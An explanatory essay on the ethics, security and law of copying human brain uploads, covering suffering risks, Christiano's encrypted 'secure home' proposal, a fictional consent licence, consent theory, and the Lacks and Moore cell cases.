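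One reported objection is that people can already torture animals in secret quite easily. The reply is that a digital mind could suffer far more intensely than any living creature, and probably for longer. The longer duration follows from the control any holder has over a copy, but the greater intensity is less certain for uploads, because a faithful emulation can feel only what a human brain can feel. Greater pain would require editing that early holders may be unable to do, though they could keep a copy near the human maximum without letting it faint or die.

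The objection does show that secrecy alone can't explain why uploads would need stricter policing than animals do. The case for stricter policing has to rest on both the amount of suffering one person could cause and the moral status of the victim. The author concedes that full prevention would probably take intensive monitoring, which threatens privacy and concentrates power, and leaves open how to deal with these problems. One suggestion is to look for allies with similar needs, since protection against engineered diseases may eventually require intensive monitoring too.

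### Whether the chance of capture rises or falls

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. One private torturer would fall far short of that. But a holder who continuously tortured a hundred copies at a thousand times normal speed would cause as much suffering as someone who continuously tortured 100,000 people. If one person in 100,000 did this, about 80,000 holders in all, the total would equal the continuous torture of everyone now alive. If computers were as efficient as brains, which use about 20 watts each, this would take 160 gigawatts, or roughly a twentieth of the world's present electricity. Cruelty could hardly reach this scale in secret unless computers became much more efficient than brains.

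There is also an economic reason to expect less torture, since it seldom makes money and uses computing time that the owner could have sold. If uploads became common, torture would probably account for a small fraction of their experience. How reassuring this is depends on one's ethics. As Sotala and Gloor explain, a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept even an astronomical amount of suffering if it allowed a larger amount of happiness. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. People can reject the utilitarian sum without going that far, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst off, who would probably include tortured uploads.

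A reader argued to the paper's authors that, over a long enough time, somebody cruel will get hold of a copy of any given upload, so it might be kinder to destroy people's brains before anyone can scan them. One of the authors replied that the same reasoning would count against living for a very long time in an ordinary body, since an immortal human might also be kidnapped eventually. The author added that if capture becomes certain given enough time, so should escape. The author also noted that people in times of tribal warfare ran a real risk of capture and enslavement, which many societies have since nearly removed, and suggested that societies of uploads might do the same.

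The reply is correct about the mathematics. If the chance of capture is 0.1 percent every year, the cumulative chance reaches 63 percent over a thousand years and keeps rising towards certainty. If the annual chance starts at 0.1 percent but halves every 50 years, the cumulative chance never exceeds about 7 percent, however long the upload lives. Eventual capture is therefore certain only if societies stop getting safer, or improve too slowly.

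The historical comparison with slavery and kidnapping is weaker, because societies reduced both partly by noticing them. Captives escaped and told others, and families searched for the missing. When a thief copies a scan, nobody goes missing, so the authorities may not learn that their security failed. Escape would also achieve less for an upload, because an instance that escaped onto the network would leave its scan behind, and the holder could start another from it.

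A scan stolen while security is poor can also be stored until computing is cheap enough for whoever then owns it to run it, even if theft has become almost impossible by then. Better security would make new thefts less likely, but it could not recover copies already stolen, and falling prices would make it more likely that somebody runs them. The people scanned early would therefore be the most exposed.

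## Protecting a mind from the owner of the computer: Christiano's encryption proposal

Whoever controls a computer can normally read, copy and change whatever runs on it. Ordinary encryption doesn't prevent this, because the computer has to decrypt a file before running it. The Virtual Brain, a service that models people's brains on European supercomputers, already faces this problem. *Brain Modelling as a Service* (2021) explains that researchers encrypt personal data before sending them, and that the decryption key stays in the memory of one isolated process. This isolation keeps out intruders and other users, but a hostile owner of the supercomputer could alter the software that enforces it.

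Some processors have a sealed area meant to keep out even the machine's owner. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) cites a system built on such chips whose designers assumed that no attacker could "physically open and manipulate" them. Someone who keeps a stolen upload at home can open the chips in his own machine. According to *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware. Copy protection for films and music has a similar record. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) argues that it always fails because it depends on a secret inside the customer's own machine, and one skilled attacker who extracts the secret can share it with everyone.

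### A home that the holder cannot enter

*Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a way to protect an upload from someone who has both its code and the computer running it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, had "Lena" in mind. He presented the idea as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction.

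The upload would live in a virtual home and control every detail. It would decide whether and how to hear people outside. It could visit worlds run by others and return home at any time, or pause itself for any length of time, even permanently. Nobody else could tamper with its simulated body or its mental state. Simulating such a home would add little to the computation needed to run the brain. The difficulty is preventing the computer's owner from interfering with it.

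One tool for this is homomorphic encryption, which the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) defines as encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data without the key. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013) compares it to a locked glove box, in which a goldsmith can turn a customer's gold into a necklace but can't take the gold out. In a toy version, someone hides the numbers 4 and 5 by adding the secret numbers 731 and 268. A stranger who receives 735 and 273 can add them to get 1,008 without learning the original numbers. The owner then subtracts both secret numbers and gets 9. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allows both addition and multiplication, which together are enough to build any calculation.

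*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, applies this to a brain. Its writer imagines giving a stranger an encrypted brain state. The stranger computes a year of the brain's activity and returns the result, which only the writer can decrypt.

Encryption alone would not protect an upload in hostile hands. The upload can't speak to anyone unless somebody with the key decrypts what it says. Whoever holds the upload can also change data he can't read. In the toy example, the stranger could add 100 to the sum, and the owner would get 109. If a holder knew which encrypted numbers represented pain signals, he could raise them and torture an upload without being able to observe it.

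Christiano therefore relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it works as before but its code reveals as little as possible. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one a rewritten version came from. A programmer can use this to hide a key in a program so that the computer's owner can't find it. One reader of *Secure homes for digital people* called the technique "moon math", but thought it better than nothing.

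Obfuscation works on calculations of fixed length, whereas a mind runs indefinitely. Christiano's solution is to obfuscate a small program, the controller, that contains a secret key and computes one step of the upload's life at a time:

1. The holder gives the controller the upload's encrypted state and any new input, such as a message.
2. The controller checks the digital signature on the state. Only someone with the secret key can produce this signature, and it stops matching if anybody changes the state.
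3. If the signature matches, the controller decrypts the state and computes the next one.
4. The controller encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it with anything the upload has chosen to say.

If *S*[*t*] is the state at step *t* and *C* is the program for the brain and its home, the calculation in the third step is

(*S*[*t*+1], output[*t*]) = *C*(*S*[*t*], input[*t*]).

A holder who raised a pain signal would invalidate the signature, so the controller would not run the altered state. The holder could still decide when and how fast to run the upload and which messages reached it. The holder could also start several copies from one state, return to an earlier state, or stop the upload permanently.

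### Deletion, neglect and isolation

Encryption can't force the holder to provide computing time. If the holder provides too little, the home's software can negotiate for more or pause the upload until it arrives. Pausing spares the upload an unpleasant existence, but the holder decides whether the upload ever runs again.

Readers pointed out that a holder could also cut the upload off from everyone, which amounts to solitary confinement. Christiano replied that the upload could pause itself or find something else to do at home. If it could reach a friend in another secure home, the two could have a call that felt like sitting in the same room, and encryption would stop the holder from listening in or impersonating the friend. But the holder could still cut the connection. A reader suggested that an isolated upload could make its own companions, perhaps from a modified copy of itself. This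 might relieve the loneliness, but it would also make a second mind captive.

The home's software could have flaws too. A holder can try trillions of malicious inputs to find one that makes the program release the upload's code. Christiano thinks the home would have to be extremely simple to survive this with today's software engineering, but he expects programmers will eventually be able to write a secure one. He also worries that somebody might persuade the upload to hand over its own code. The upload could guard against this by giving up its ability to inspect the code.

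### Rewinding and extra copies

Persuasion is much more dangerous if the holder can rewind the upload, because he can try a new approach after each failure. The upload might also have told him things in earlier runs that it no longer remembers.

To prevent this, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device with its own secret key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the current count, then raises the count by one. Suppose the holder saves the upload at step 500 and sends it a message. The device signs the message with the number 500 and raises the count to 501. If he restores the saved state and tries a different message, the controller requires a signature for 500, which the device will no longer give. An authorised copy needs a second device and the upload's consent.

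The holder can still reuse the old message with its old signature. He learns nothing from an exact repeat, but the upload lives through the same hour again. If Bostrom is right that identical runs contain separate experiences, repeating a frightening hour a thousand times causes a thousand hours of fear. The device therefore protects an upload better against manipulation than against repeated suffering.

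It also makes the protection depend again on hardware in the holder's possession. A trusted outsider could sign the inputs over a network instead, but each new input would have to wait for a reply. Christiano acknowledges that the upload has to trust someone outside in either case.

He also considers a simpler kind of device, which contains two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. When the upload is created, it chooses the first 100 devices. With each new input, whoever runs the upload must supply the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the next step. The controller turns the input and those serial numbers into a string of 100 ones and zeros, and each digit determines which secret that person must extract from one of the current devices. A different input would almost certainly give a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret, which it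 will not do.

A string of 100 digits is too short for real use. An attacker could find two inputs that give the same string in roughly 2 to the power 50, or a thousand trillion, trial calculations. Modern computers can do that many, but they could not do the number needed for a string of 256 digits. Each device also works for only one step, so an upload that accepted one batch of input a minute would use up 144,000 devices a day.

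A quantum version might remove the need to trust a manufacturer. The holder would keep a small quantum computer containing a secret that the laws of physics prevent him from copying, and each new input would irreversibly change the secret. Christiano thinks this idea has at least an 85 percent chance of working, but says an expert needs to analyze it further. The scheme would not protect a copy made before the upload sets up its secret, because a holder could start many such copies and set up a separate secret for each. It would also fail against a future quantum computer large enough to run the whole home.

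One reader proposed using a blockchain, a type of public record. The upload would regularly post a short code computed from its current state, and would stop running if it saw too many posts from other copies of itself. It could also compare its own sense of time with the dates in the record to work out how fast it was running. A holder could show it a forged record, but making a convincing one would take a great deal of computing. The reader conceded that this method limits only copies that differ, because identical copies post identical codes.

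All these defences make deletion harder to undo. If the upload can't run twice from the same state, an ordinary backup is useless, because starting it looks the same as rewinding. A rescuer could restore a lost upload only by feeding the backup every signed input received since it was made, in the original order, and a hostile holder is unlikely to hand those over. Trusted parties could instead certify that the main instance was gone and let the backup take new inputs. But the upload would lose everything since the backup, perhaps years, and a holder who faked the deletion would get a second copy. Another suggestion was an agency that regularly makes holders prove that their uploads are still running, and punishes those who can't. This might deter a company with a business to protect, but the agency would never learn of an upload hidden in someone's home.

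A holder who can't rewind an upload may still be able to manipulate it. A reader warned that the holder could train an AI model on the upload's past conversations and practise on the model until he found an approach that worked. The upload could disguise its way of speaking or avoid people it didn't trust, but either would make lasting friendships difficult.

### The price of encryption

Christiano estimates that obfuscation with current methods would slow a program by a factor of about ten billion. He suggests doing most of the computation under homomorphic encryption and obfuscating only the controller that checks and decrypts the results. He guesses that homomorphic encryption will eventually slow a program by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. He thinks specialised methods might reduce the total slowdown to a factor of two, because they would need to hide only the brain's state from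 the holder, not the fact that the program is a brain. But he also finds a factor of 10,000 plausible.

The table applies these factors to an upload that would run at normal speed without encryption. The last column assumes that computers are as efficient as the brain, which uses 20 watts, and that the power needed rises in proportion to the extra work.

| Slowdown | Clock time for one subjective hour | Power needed to run at normal speed |
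|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 40 watts |
| 100 | 4 days | 2 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 20 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 200 kilowatts |
| 10 billion | 1.1 million years | 200 gigawatts |

Engineers have already made encrypted computation much faster. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* describes the first schemes as unusable but says an IBM software library later improved performance by several orders of magnitude. *Communications of the ACM* reports that Gentry now works for a company developing chips for encrypted computation. In 2025 the French research institute CEA-List developed a virtual processor that works on encrypted 8-bit numbers. CEA-List's *Fast fully-homomorphic encryption* describes the results as better than the state of the art.

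An emulated brain may be especially hard to run in encrypted form. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a newsletter by a self-described amateur worried about "hell simulations", quotes someone who built an encrypted neural network for the US Department of Defense. He found that the encryption either restricted the kinds of calculation or took far too long, and that comparing a number with zero, a common way to decide whether an artificial neuron is active, was hard to do on encrypted data. Even the fruit fly model, with its simple neurons, must compare each neuron's voltage with a threshold at every step, so an encrypted brain would need an enormous number of such comparisons.

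Christiano expects that most uploads will never have this protection because of its cost. Hanson's economics supports him. If an uploaded accountant costs 10,000 dollars a year to run and competition holds the price of its work at 10,050, encryption that even doubled the running cost would put it out of business.

### Attackers, defenders and open research

The proposal can work only if defenders can beat attackers who own the machine and have unlimited time. Eckersley and Sandberg think the safety of emulation in general depends on a similar contest in computer security. According to the forum notice *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins".

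Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors would also keep private holders from running many copies of an upload, but they would make strong encryption impractical, so the first people scanned would probably go without it. Less confidently, Eckersley and Sandberg suggest scanning brains before anyone fully understands them, so that there are more emulations at the start. Thieves would then have more scans to steal, though early thieves would find them harder to edit.

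Their cautious support for open-source development assumes that defenders win. If they do, many people can examine the technology without putting anyone's scan at risk. Christiano's design suits open development because it should remain secure even when the holder knows exactly how it works. Outsiders could therefore look for flaws in the home and the controller while each upload's key stayed secret.

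*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to open research for a different reason. Researchers would have to produce partial emulations before whole ones, and the partial ones could give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. A participant in the discussion opposes neuroscience that erodes the human brain's current "security-through-obscurity", but such obscurity doesn't prevent copying or rewinding.

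### Hiding a mind from an inspector

The same mathematics could hide an abused mind from someone trying to help it. In October 2025 the blogger jessicata argued in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that an encrypted mind could be conscious even if nobody had the key. The argument assumes that an ordinary program can be conscious. If a company encrypts its uploads while they work and decrypts the results afterwards, the results are the same as without encryption, so it would be odd if nobody had experienced the work. If the key is then moved a light-year away, one centimetre at a time, no single step seems likely to end consciousness. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't end it either, since that wouldn't affect what happens in the computer.

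*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified form of the same encryption and reaches the opposite conclusion, that no program can generate the experiences of a particular human being. The mailing-list writer found both answers puzzling. If the encrypted brain is conscious, how does it know its own thoughts without the key? A fairly good answer is that living people don't need to decode their neurons to know what they think. For anyone who accepts that uploads can feel, jessicata's argument is strong, and encrypting an upload doesn't excuse hurting it.

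An inspector without the key would see only random-looking numbers. A participant in the discussion of *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* pointed out that she couldn't follow what the mind perceived or did, or even tell whether it was in a similar state at two different times. She therefore couldn't use a detector to find out whether it was suffering. Another participant suggested that an observer could encrypt a copy of herself in the same way and examine the mind from inside the calculation. The copy might learn everything about the mind, but her report would be encrypted too.

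A holder working at home has simpler ways to hide, such as switching the computer off and encrypting the disk. Homomorphic encryption would help him most on rented machines, because the data centre's staff could no longer check what they were running. It would also increase his electricity use. Carboncopies expects a malicious operator's power consumption and hardware purchases to reveal him. If encryption slowed computation a thousandfold, running a hundred copies at normal speed would take two megawatts instead of two kilowatts. As encryption became more efficient, this extra power use would shrink and be less useful to an inspector.

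Whether a court could demand the decryption key depends partly on why the holder is running the mind. An employer needs a key to read the mind's work, and a sadist who wants to watch it suffer needs one to see it, so a court could demand the key from either. Someone content to know that the suffering is happening could destroy the key.

Cryptographers can already prove certain facts about hidden data without revealing it. An upload's host might one day use such a proof to show an inspector that an encrypted program contains an approved home, whose occupant can refuse messages and pause itself. The inspector would not learn what the occupant was thinking or whether it was happy. But encrypted minds would look much like encrypted medical or financial records, so to catch unapproved minds, an inspection system would have to demand proofs from hospitals and banks too.

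### The holders it would stop

The design would work best against someone who wants labour. A protected upload can ignore orders, and the holder can't punish it with pain, so he has little reason to run it. A sadist would lose control over its body and surroundings, though he could still isolate, deceive or delete it. An interrogator could keep rewinding it unless the upload also had a trustworthy device to prevent that. A thief might store the encrypted file until someone finds a flaw in the encryption, and the upload couldn't update a copy it didn't know about.

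The design does not protect an upload from anyone who has the scan before it is encrypted. The slicing method kills the original person, so she has to rely on the company to build the home, encrypt her upload properly and destroy every unprotected version, including the brain images. If an employee copied the file before it was encrypted, his copy would run without a home or a controller, and the company could not add them later.

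## Consent given in advance: a fictional licence for running copies of a person

Encryption is meant to make it impossible to abuse a copy. A licence is a weaker safeguard, which lets other people run copies on stated terms and relies on them having some reason to comply. DataPacRat imagined such a licence in 2015 in *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a story written as a user guide dated 2040. LoadBear died in 2028, having arranged for a cryonics organisation to preserve him, and a society that shared his hopes had his brain scanned in 2037. His running copies want to minimise the chance that every version of him will disappear, so they let anyone download the scan and start new instances. By 2040, 2,387 instances are running and about 15,000 more copies are in storage.

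### The terms

A holder who wants to stay within LoadBear's licence has to accept these conditions:

- **Debt.** An instance owes its holder for the cost of running it. The debt must be reasonable, and the instance must have a fair chance of paying it off. Otherwise the holder must set it free.
- **Torture.** The holder may not torture an instance.
- **Outside contact.** The instance must have uncensored access to at least one of seven named bodies, which include the Government of Canada and a network run by LoadBear's own copies.
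- **Editing.** The holder needs the instance's permission, or confirmation from a recognised third party that editing without permission is the least bad option.
- **Rollback.** The holder may not reset an instance without its prior consent.
- **Storage.** A holder who no longer wants an instance should pause it and store it, or give it to someone who will.

Consent counts only if it comes from a competent mind, so an instance isn't bound by anything it agreed to after the holder got it drunk. Running an instance slowly is allowed.

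The debt term protects an instance less than it seems to. In the story, renting hardware for one instance costs about 7,000 dollars a year. With the recommended software, the instance can work half the time, or 4,380 hours a year, so it must earn 1.60 dollars an hour to cover the rent. At 2 dollars an hour, the minimum LoadBear advises his freed copies to charge, it would have 1,760 dollars left each year and could pay off a debt of 10,000 dollars at 10 percent interest in about nine years. But if competition reduced its wage to 1.80 dollars, it would have less than 900 dollars left to pay 1,000 dollars of interest, and the debt would grow every year. A debt that was reasonable at the start can therefore become permanent, and the licence never requires the holder to acknowledge this and release the instance.

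At the same rent, a four-hour job costs 3.20 dollars, but a drive large enough to store the copy afterwards costs about 200. A holder who used short-lived copies, like the spurs in Hanson's economy, would pay about sixty times as much to store each one as to run it. In the notes, DataPacRat asks whether the licence permits copies that work briefly and are then deleted, but doesn't answer. The licence also sets no date for waking a stored instance, so a holder could leave one on a shelf forever and still comply. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time.

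### Why a holder might keep to the terms

Under the licence, the holder gets a cheap, willing worker and the instance gets to keep running. Each instance also has a reason to honour the terms, because people will be more willing to run LoadBears if LoadBears are known for keeping their word. If a holder breaks the terms, the instance stops cooperating, considers itself free and tries to move to another server. Outside contact makes the other terms easier to enforce, because the instance can report violations to someone.

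LoadBear argues that secretly running captive copies would make little sense. The holder would pay for computing, get no cooperation, and eventually have to delete the copies to keep the secret. Depending on where he lived, he could face charges ranging from kidnapping to copyright infringement.

This argument assumes that the holder wants cooperation. A sadist doesn't, and an interrogator may expect to manage without it. Neither has to steal the scan, because LoadBear has published it. A new instance remembers nothing after 2028, so it would struggle to tell a real Canadian government official from one the holder had invented. While alive, LoadBear devised passwords for recognising other copies of himself, but anyone who studies the published scan closely enough can find them.

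The story has several such failures. Another 182 instances have missed their scheduled check-ins and are presumed or known to have been paused or deleted. They make up about 7 percent of known instances, a count that leaves out any that nobody announced. A human trafficking ring tried to alter LoadBear so that he couldn't report its crimes. Twenty altered copies survived the police raids and now run slowly in a safe environment while researchers look for a cure. Three more, recovered from holders who appeared to be insane, are kept the same way. Another instance lost its connection to the outside world and worked alone for thirty subjective years. When it found a way around its restrictions, the computer detected this and shut it down.

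These events are invented, but DataPacRat expected some holders to humiliate LoadBears because of how real people behave. On websites where people write interactive stories together, some contributors who imagine having complete power over another person use it to humiliate that person.

### Whether the original can agree for an instance

Even if every holder obeyed the licence, someone would still have to agree to it on behalf of the instances. The simplest argument for letting the original agree is that each instance remembers agreeing. It knew that it might wake up as a copy, and it still has the values that led it to sign. People also bind their later selves when they take out a mortgage or join an army.

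Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur who writes about digital minds, goes further in IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* (2011). She argues that a mindclone, a conscious software version of someone, is the same person as its original. In her view, a woman who may authorise twenty-two operations on her own face may therefore also authorise a mindclone of herself. Any pain or fear the mindclone felt would be her own, since she would now have both a brain and a program.

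LoadBear's instances don't meet the simple condition. His scan contains his memories up to his death, and his running copies drew up the licence years later, so a new instance has to learn its terms from an introductory script. LoadBear asked for his brain to be scanned, but copies that had since diverged from him agreed to the licence on behalf of all future instances. DataPacRat was more careful about consent in real life, and used a fictional name in early drafts so that nobody could hold him to terms he hadn't intended.

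An original who signs before the scan may be agreeing to suffering that she will never bear. In Rothblatt's comparison with surgery, the woman who consents also wakes up with the bruises, whereas a woman who consents to a painful experiment on her copies need not feel any of the pain. If one of ten instances is to undergo the experiment, somebody is certain to suffer. She might say that she accepted a one in ten chance of being the unlucky copy, but this differs from an ordinary gamble, because a gambler may win and then nobody is hurt.

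The claim that original and copy are one person also doesn't let the holder use an old signature to override an instance's present refusal. If an instance asks him to stop, then on Rothblatt's view the person who gave consent is now withdrawing it. If the instance is someone else, it never consented.

Bradley and Saad raise further problems in discussing Emma, an emulation whose makers train her to like her work. Her makers can't get her consent to the process that makes her willing, because the process has to come first. Consent should also be informed, which is impossible if the work depends on deceiving her. And because the training would normally be seriously harmful and is mainly for other people's benefit, it needs stronger evidence of consent than ordinary treatment does, as donating a kidney to a stranger does. The first problem is much smaller for an upload of an adult who formed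 her own wishes before the scan, but the other two apply to her fully.

### Slavery contracts and living wills

Philosophers have disagreed about whether people can sell themselves into slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that such a contract should be void, because we respect a man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all his future choices. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow the sale. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had pointed out in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even a man who could give himself away could not give away his children, who are born free.

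Anyone who signs away an instance's freedom has to answer Mill's objection if the instance is the same person, and Rousseau's if it is someone new. The contract is acceptable only to somebody who agrees with Nozick about slavery and with Rothblatt about identity. LoadBear's licence stops short of slavery, since an instance can in principle pay its debt and leave. It is closer to the indentures under which poor migrants worked off the price of their passage, which also depended on honest accounts and a real end date.

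Advance directives, or living wills, which state what treatment a person wants if she later becomes unable to decide, are a more sympathetic comparison. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy. He supposes that, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He argues that doctors should respect it, because she had a right to shape her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser (1995) objected that following the document would sacrifice a contented patient to the wishes of someone who could not have known what the patient's life would be like now.

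Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument wouldn't allow an original to overrule a healthy instance. A living will takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, but a healthy instance still can, so its own answer should replace the document. An advance directive would be useful for a damaged instance that can't form or express a wish. In the talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg raised the possibility of storing such an instance indefinitely. The original is best placed to say, before the scan, whether she would want that.

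### Permission that outlives its purpose

Suppose that in 2040 a woman lets a university harmlessly scan her brain and run one instance for two weeks to study memory. The study goes well, and the scan stays in an archive. In 2075 a company that has bought the archive starts a thousand instances and uses each for a year to test advertisements.

Each instance wakes up remembering just signing the form, and would truthfully confirm its signature. But the woman agreed to 14 days of subjective time, and the company is using a thousand years, about 26,000 times as much. She also agreed to help a university with medical research, in a world where her husband was alive and nobody could edit an upload. All of that may have changed by 2075, and an instance can't take the changes into account until somebody tells it.

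The woman herself may have changed her mind. If she read about abuses in 2060 and asked the archive to delete the scan, no instance started from the 2040 scan would remember her request. Every new instance would sincerely report a willingness that she had since given up. Her withdrawal should be enough to stop anyone from starting more instances, but it shouldn't automatically end those already running, because they have lives of their own and may want to continue.

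The company could ask each instance for fresh consent but manipulate the result. It could start a hundred instances, explain the job differently to each, keep the one that agreed and delete the rest. It could then give every later instance the explanation that had worked. LoadBear's rule against rollback wouldn't prevent this, because his licence lets a holder start any number of instances from the original scan, so an instance's agreement means little without a record of how many others refused.

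Consent can also fail without any cheating. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft in a thought experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers design it to want, above all else, to plunge into the sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad argue that such a mind should be free to reflect on its values and perhaps change them, and that using it could become wrong if its values changed. Using an instance that enjoys its work at first could become wrong in the same way. After a year, it has a year of experience that the person lacked when they signed the licence, and it may no longer want to do the work.

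### Consent from a committee

Nobody can ask a mind whether it wants to exist before creating it. In IEET's article, Rothblatt proposes letting someone else consent for it, as parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. An ethics committee would consent for a new digital mind, and would have to put that mind's interests before the success of the experiment.

She proposes building the mind in stages. Developers would first test its capacity to reason, then add feelings without a self to experience them, and then add a particular person's memories. The mind would become conscious only in the last step, which would connect these parts. The committee would first approve a small part of this connection for a short time, much as drug trials begin with a tiny dose. It would allow more if the results were good. If the instruments showed serious distress, the researchers would put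 the mind to sleep.

The gradual approvals and the duty to pause are sensible, but the stages would be hard to apply to an upload because a brain scan doesn't separate reasoning, feelings and memories. The claim that pain without a self is harmless is also doubtful. Rothblatt follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a creature needs a concept of itself to suffer, and she accepts that this excludes most animals. If mice can suffer, researchers should not treat the second stage as safe.

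Parents usually raise the child they agreed to have, and the law can punish them if they harm it, while a committee approves an experiment and moves on to the next. Rothblatt concedes that some tortured minds may result by accident, and that the first mindclones will probably appear with little or no formal protection, because regulators will think of them as "just code". No committee would then review the creation of the minds in the greatest danger.

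For human uploads, a committee would more often have to decide whether volunteers understood what they were agreeing to. In his 2014 article, Sandberg argues that volunteering for a scan that destroys a living brain amounts to assisted suicide, with an unknown chance that anyone will wake up afterwards. Scanning someone who has already died is easier to justify under existing rules on donated bodies, but a successful emulation would have no clear legal status.

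Researchers will probably emulate animals first, as Live Science reports. Human volunteers could learn from the results how often emulations fail, but they would learn less about what failure feels like, because a mouse can't describe it. The first volunteers would therefore be agreeing to a risk that nobody could properly explain, and some would be dying, with few other hopes. That is a good reason for a committee to check their consent, but not to give it for them.

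### Destroying a scan to prevent abuse

A person may also refuse to be uploaded at all. A written refusal, like a licence, depends on other people respecting it, whereas destroying the brain or the only scan does not. This gives some force to the argument for destroying people's brains before a cruel holder can capture their uploads. A reader of *The Age of Em* posted this argument online and asked others to refute it. The reader imagined a soldier about to be captured by an enemy that uploads prisoners and tortures the copies. The soldier spends his last free minutes making his comrades' brains unrecoverable, although this means the enemy will capture him.

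The soldier's act is admirable if his comrades would have wanted it, but the argument wrongly extends the same treatment to people who want to live. One participant answered that nobody is in a position to decide what risks other people should take, and that a person with this fear could destroy his own brain. Another said he would fight anyone who tried to protect him this way. A third would support deletion for people who reasonably expected an unusually bad future, but only if they chose it, and thought destroying someone's last copy without permission was especially terrible.

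The person who had made the argument replied that destroying a brain is like running an advertisement that persuades people to stop smoking, since both change someone's future risks without his asking. But a smoker can ignore the advertisement, while someone whose brain has been destroyed can no longer choose to take the risk, and he also loses whatever good his upload might have experienced.

The discussion then turned to a harder case, in which somebody has put stolen copies of two people in a torture simulation on a satellite that no one can reach. One of the originals has a laser and a few minutes to use it. The participant who had promised to fight for his life said he wouldn't mind if the other fired without asking him, because his main copy would survive. The copies on the satellite might still disagree, and each has a life of its own to lose. But when nobody can ask or rescue them,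 and they can expect only torture, it is reasonable to assume they would want it to end.

Destroying an idle scan is different because nobody is experiencing anything. The person it was made from should be free to destroy it for any reason. After her death, a custodian should follow her instructions, even if the custodian thinks them too hopeful. If she left none, the last scan may be her only chance of living again, and fear of what a thief might do is a weak reason to take that chance away. Better security or offline storage would reduce the danger without making the decision for her.

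### What a consent rule would need

No consent rule can restrain a holder whom nobody can find. For everyone else, the failures above suggest seven requirements:

1. **Limits on use.** The permission should name the holder, the purpose, the number of instances and the total subjective time. Without these limits, a two-week study can turn into a thousand years of testing advertisements.
2. **An expiry date.** After that date, a holder should need new permission from the original if she is alive. A new instance should also hear what has changed since the scan before it decides whether to take part.
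3. **A way out.** An instance should be able to stop working, and to pause itself or move elsewhere, even if it still owes money. Otherwise falling wages can turn LoadBear's reasonable debt into lifelong servitude.
4. **A record of refusals.** The holder should have to report every instance started and what it answered, so that he can't delete the ones that refuse and show only the one that agreed.
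5. **Contact that the holder can't fake.** The original should choose an outside body before the scan and arrange a way for her instances to recognise it that the scan doesn't give away. That body should investigate when an instance misses a check-in, since LoadBear's network can only presume what happened to many of its 182 missing copies.
6. **Instructions for damage.** The original should say when to pause, store or end an instance that can't express a wish. An independent guardian should carry out those instructions and stay responsible for the instance as long as it exists, which Rothblatt's committee would not do.
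7. **Control over deletion.** The original should be able to stop new instances and have every stored scan destroyed. Nobody else should destroy the last one against her wishes, however kind the motive.

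## What existing law would give a person whose brain scan was copied

No legislature has written a law for uploads, so anyone whose scan was copied would have to rely on laws made for other purposes. Suppose a woman in California has her brain scanned without being harmed, which nobody can do today, and pays a company to store the file. Ten years later the company sells a copy to a man who runs it at home, and one of the company's former employees tells her. She wants to be compensated, to make the man stop, and to get help for the instance. If the scan had killed her, her executor would have to bring her claims, and some would have ended with her death.

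Her simplest claim is for breach of contract, if the storage agreement forbade the sale. She could bring it only against the company, because the buyer never promised her anything, and a court would normally award money. The instance could not bring the claim for her. JURIST points out that uploads in the series *Upload* have no legal protection even when the company that runs them breaks its own terms.

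### Cells taken from Henrietta Lacks and John Moore

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her knowledge or permission, which was legal at the time. She died of cervical cancer at 31. WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells* (2026) reports that most cells died soon after leaving the body, but hers kept multiplying, so laboratories anywhere could work with identical cells. The resulting HeLa line contributed to the polio vaccine and to genetic mapping. Johns Hopkins denies ever selling the cells or profiting from them, but many companies have patented ways of using them.

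The leading judgment on who owns cells after they leave the body is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). The case had not gone to trial, so the judges assumed that John Moore's allegations were true. Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at the university's Los Angeles hospital, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. Golde had already arranged to use part of it for research and didn't tell him. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him his health required it. Meanwhile, Golde grew a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, which the university patented. A company gave Golde 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least 330,000 dollars.

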